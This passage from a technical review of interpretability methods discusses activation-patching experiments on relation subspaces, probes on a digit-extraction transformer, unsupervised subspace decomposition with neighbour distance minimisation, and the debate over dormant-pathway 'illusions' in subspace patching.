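For facts, a subspace with fewer than 2% of the dimensions restores most of the lost accuracy, and the remaining dimensions restore none on their own. The whole activation restores more than the subspace alone, so part of the effect requires both the subspace and the remaining dimensions. The French result is weaker, and Tang and colleagues suggest that vocabulary and other factors outside the subspace also contribute.

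They also tried to redirect the model from one relation to another. They took an entity that appears in two relations and patched activations from a prompt for one relation (the donor) into a prompt for the other. The answer followed the donor's relation 58.8% of the time with the learned subspace, 2.3% with a random subspace of the same rank and 3.3% with a subspace fitted to an unrelated task. Without a patch, the rate was 2.5%. The random subspace is a weak control because 73 random dimensions out of 4,096 contain on average only 1.8% of the squared difference between two activations. The subspace from the unrelated task is a better control because it comes from the same fitting procedure.

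Neither control shows that the subspace holds the relation rather than the answer. Tang and colleagues fitted the subspace to the output vectors of correct answers, at a layer where the model has nearly finished computing. In the recovery test, the donor and the recipient ask the same question, so copying "Paris" from one to the other would work as well as copying the instruction to name a capital. The redirection test has the same weakness, because it keeps the entity fixed and the donor's activation may already contain the new answer.

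A test with five relations and three prompt formats gives some support for a relation subspace. Activations clustered more strongly by relation in the subspace than in the full activation space (silhouette 0.411 versus 0.112) and less by format (−0.007 versus 0.129), so the subspace discards most of the formatting. But a subspace that held only answers could produce the same clusters, because the answers to one relation also resemble each other. They may all be capitals, for example, or all languages.

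Using a donor prompt with a different question from the recipient's would distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the donor's question is about the capital of France, and the recipient's is about Germany and follows shuffled examples. An output of "Berlin" would mean that the patch had transferred the relation, while "Paris" would mean that it had transferred the answer. A contrastive probe could also test for the relation directly. Its positive pairs would be prompts that demonstrate the same relation but have questions about different countries, and therefore different answers. A hard negative would have a question about the anchor's country under another relation.

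The complement also carries some of the signal. In a further experiment, Tang and colleagues started from a prompt without examples and added only the change that the examples cause in either the subspace or the complement. Adding the complement's change gave an accuracy of 39% for one example and 58% for twelve, while adding the subspace's change gave 51% and about 66%. The complement's result is hard to reconcile with its recovery rate of zero in the main experiment, which also used twelve examples. Tang and colleagues conclude that the subspace carries most of the recoverable signal but not all of it.

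### Readable values that the output does not use

An arithmetic experiment shows how far a probe's findings can differ from what the output depends on. In *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026), the model is a small transformer that the researchers trained from scratch, so this is not a test of a general language model. Each prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and the model has to write the digit of N at that position in base B. In base 16, for example, 255 has the digit 15 in positions 0 and 1, and 00 in position 2. The formula is

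answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It suggests a procedure in stages: raise B to the power D, divide N by the result, round down and take the remainder. Three training runs reached an average accuracy of 99.83% on combinations of numbers and bases that the model hadn't seen in training.

Linear probes on the trained model recovered the intermediate values of the staged procedure, but probes on untrained copies of the network also recovered them, in some cases nearly as well, so the model didn't need to learn the task to make them readable. In the trained model, the probes read these values at the last input token, the digit D, whose activations can combine all three inputs because N and B come before it. They recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 at layer 0 and the quotient N/B^D with an R² of 0.96 at layer 2. The final answer became readable late in the network, at the output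 positions, with an R² of 0.94. Linear regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.25, 0.50 and 0.33 for the same three quantities.

Darade and Thorat tested what the output positions receive from the D token by patching the keys and values that those positions read from it, replacing them with those of a donor prompt. They left the token's own activations unchanged. The donor differed from the recipient in only one of the three inputs and always had a different answer.

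| Donor differs in | Recipient's own answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

A donor with a different N or B changed no answers, but it would have changed some if the output positions received the quotient along this route. The route carries the digit position, even though the quotient is readable where the route begins.

Blocking attention gave a similar result. When Darade and Thorat stopped the output positions from reading the D token in layers 4 to 9, accuracy stayed at 99.75%. It was still 91.0% with layers 2 to 9 blocked, but fell to 35.1% when they also blocked layer 1. Attention in layer 1 reads the token's state after layer 0, before the quotient is most readable. In a search for the smallest useful set of attention connections, about 20% of them were enough for 93.4% accuracy. In this reduced network, N, B and D reached the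 output positions by mostly separate routes.

The model may still compute the quotient at the output positions, because Darade and Thorat didn't work out how these positions combine the three inputs. But they rule out that the output gets the quotient from the place where the probe found it. A contrastive probe could lead to the same mistake. If it paired problems with equal quotients and read the D token, it could match new problems accurately, and its subspace might pass Merin's test for computed rather than copied values, but patching that subspace along the route to the output would still have no effect.

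### Splitting the space without pairs

In the experiments so far, the researcher decided in advance which operation or value to look for. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) instead divides the whole activation space and examines the parts afterwards. Its method, neighbour distance minimisation, is linear and works on frozen models, but it isn't contrastive because it uses neither positive pairs nor negatives.

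The method learns an orthogonal matrix R, which can only rotate or reflect the activations. It then cuts the coordinates of each rotated activation into blocks, and each block is one subspace. Write hₙ,ₛ for the part of activation n in block s, and let n* be the activation closest to n within that block. Training changes R to minimise

L = (1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖hₙ,ₛ − hₙ*,ₛ‖

The projections can't collapse to one point, even without negatives, because R can't shrink the activations. Training can only lower the loss by finding better directions.

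The four activations (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) show why this separates properties. With one block for identity and one for the operation, each value occurs twice in each block, so every distance to the nearest neighbour is zero. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the coordinates in each block become 2.83, 1.41, −1.41 and −2.83. The nearest neighbour in each block is then 1.41 away, and the loss is 2.83. Neighbour distances can therefore identify individual axes, which InfoNCE can't, but they don't show which axis holds the operation.

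Huang and Hahn explain the method using mutually exclusive values. The previous token can't be both "the" and "under", so a model can store all the possible previous tokens in one small subspace. Properties that vary independently need separate subspaces. Short neighbour distances mean low entropy within each block. Since rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole space, lowering the sum of the block entropies reduces the dependence between blocks. For GPT-2 Small, training begins with blocks of 32 dimensions and merges two blocks if their mutual information stays above a threshold.

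Huang and Hahn tested the result on two tasks for which other researchers had already worked out GPT-2 Small's mechanisms. In the first, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Four tests used this task and changed either the order of the names or the names themselves. They tracked the previous token, the position of the repeated name (at two layers) and the repeated name itself. In the second task, the model should complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with two digits above 32. The fifth test used this task and tracked the starting year.

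For each test, they patched one subspace at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. If the model keeps the information in one place, a single subspace should cause nearly all the change. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. With S subspaces and effects Δᵢ, it is

G = ΣᵢΣⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ)

It is 0 if all the effects are equal and (S − 1)/S if only one subspace has an effect. A large block could have a large effect simply because it holds more information of every kind, so Huang and Hahn also divided the effects by each block's size and by its variance. They averaged all three versions over the five tests.

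| Method | Average concentration |
|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse-autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| PCA, better of two versions | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Original axes | 0.21 |

Huang and Hahn consider a score above 0.6 good. In the test on years, patching one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of valid answers by 29.7 percentage points, while no other subspace lowered it by more than 5.4. Before the adjustment for size and variance, the autoencoder clusters gave more concentrated effects than this method in two of the five tests.

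They chose the settings on the same five tests, so 0.71 is probably too high an estimate for new tasks. The advantage over the clusters doesn't depend entirely on this choice, though. Of the 24 combinations of settings in their main search, 22 scored above 0.56, and the median was 0.63. With the best two settings, training on OpenWebText instead of MiniPile lowered the score from 0.71 to about 0.6.

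To find out what a subspace holds, Huang and Hahn looked for other texts whose activations had nearly the same direction in it. At layer 4, separate subspaces held the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. One subspace held both a token's identity and a relation between tokens. If the current token was fairly uncommon and had occurred earlier in the text, its activation was close to those of other repeated tokens, whatever they were. Otherwise, it was close to other activations for the same token. Huang and Hahn suggest that the current token may be a default value that the model overwrites when it detects a repetition, or that the method may have failed to separate two subspaces.

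The researchers could not interpret two of the eleven subspaces at layer 4 or four of the thirteen at layer 9. At layer 8, a subspace with a similar unexplained pattern had the largest effect in the test on the position of the repeated name. Almost all of its activations point in the same direction, so comparing directions reveals little about it. The model uses this subspace even though the researchers can't interpret it, which is the reverse of the number-base result.

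Huang and Hahn also applied the method to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that contradict the model's stored knowledge. One prompt contains the false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by a question about his field. Qwen's answers agreed with the prompt about 60% of the time. To disable the stored knowledge, they replaced both mentions of the name with an invented one and patched activations from that run into the original run. Patching a single 256-dimensional subspace made the answers agree with the prompt every time. When the invented name replaced only the first mention, which disrupts copying from the prompt, patching the same subspace had no effect. Patching a different, 64-dimensional subspace affected only the copying.

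### Dormant pathways

A successful patch can still mislead, because it may create an activation that never occurs in an ordinary run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can make a model seem to use information from a subspace when it doesn't.

Their argument needs two perpendicular directions. Along the disconnected direction, the donor and the recipient differ, but later layers ignore the difference. Along the dormant direction, later layers would respond to a change, but the donor and the recipient have the same value. Patching either direction alone does nothing. Now take the direction halfway between them:

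v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant)/√2

If δ is the difference between donor and recipient along the disconnected direction, patching along v gives

x̃ = x_r + (δ/2)(v_disconnected + v_dormant)

The patch has turned a difference that doesn't affect later layers into a change that does. For example, suppose the donor is (2, 0), the recipient is (−2, 0), and later layers read only the second coordinate. Patching along v gives (0, 2), so the second coordinate is now 2, although it was 0 in both runs.

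The problem is most likely to occur in a transformer's MLP layers. An MLP layer expands each token's activation into a wider hidden vector, then maps it back to the residual stream with a matrix, W_out. Because the hidden vector is wider, W_out must send many of its directions to zero, and these directions are disconnected. In GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to look for a direction whose patch would change the answer in the task about Mary and John. In one MLP layer, they found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer played a negligible role. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further checks on how the model uses it, and they argue that patching there is less prone to the problem.

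Makelov and colleagues connect this to fact editing. Small changes to a model's weights can replace a fact even when they are made in layers that don't seem to store it. A dormant pathway would explain this, because the edit could create a new route to the answer without changing the original one.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks spread information over many units, and think a good method should be able to discover them. They also criticise the test Makelov and colleagues use for dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues compare a patch along v with a patch along only the part of v that W_out doesn't send to zero, and take a much weaker effect from the second patch as a sign of a dormant pathway.

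The criticism uses a toy network from the original paper. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues treat the third unit as the true carrier of x. When the recipient input is 1 and the donor input is 5, patching that unit gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that the second patch gives only 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject the third unit's direction.

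This calculation leaves the remaining part of the direction shorter than 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching with a vector of length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 5, so the third unit passes. But the misleading direction, halfway between the first two units, then passes too, and without rescaling both directions fail. The objection therefore holds in a different form, because neither version of the test can distinguish the two directions in this network.

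Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. In the MLP layers, patching produced the intended name at most 4.2% of the time, although the model normally gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had mainly measured how far the patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Wu and colleagues take the low success rate to mean that the search found no real structure in these layers. Their objection weakens this example of a dormant pathway, but it doesn't affect the algebra. In the two-coordinate example, the model never normally produces the activation (0, 2), so its response to that activation doesn't show how it reaches its usual answer.

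Huang and Hahn give three reasons why the problem is less serious for their subspaces. They patch the residual stream, they check by hand what the subspaces hold, and their training reduces dependence between subspaces instead of maximising the effect of a patch. In the example, the coordinates along v and perpendicular to it always rise and fall together, so the two subspaces would have high mutual information and the method would avoid that split.

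A contrastive probe can pick up a dormant direction by accident, even though it doesn't maximise the effect of a patch. Ordinary gradient descent leaves the random starting weights of W unchanged along any direction in which the centred training activations don't vary. Patching with P could then activate that direction. The researcher can prevent this by removing from W any component along directions in which the activations hardly vary.

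Patching the whole activation is another useful check. In the two-coordinate example, this gives (2, 0) and leaves the output unchanged, so an effect from patching the subspace alone would suggest a dormant pathway. Tang and colleagues' subspace doesn't show this pattern, since patching the whole activation recovers 98.1% of the lost accuracy and patching the subspace alone recovers 78.8%. A dormant pathway is therefore a less likely explanation for their result than a copied answer.
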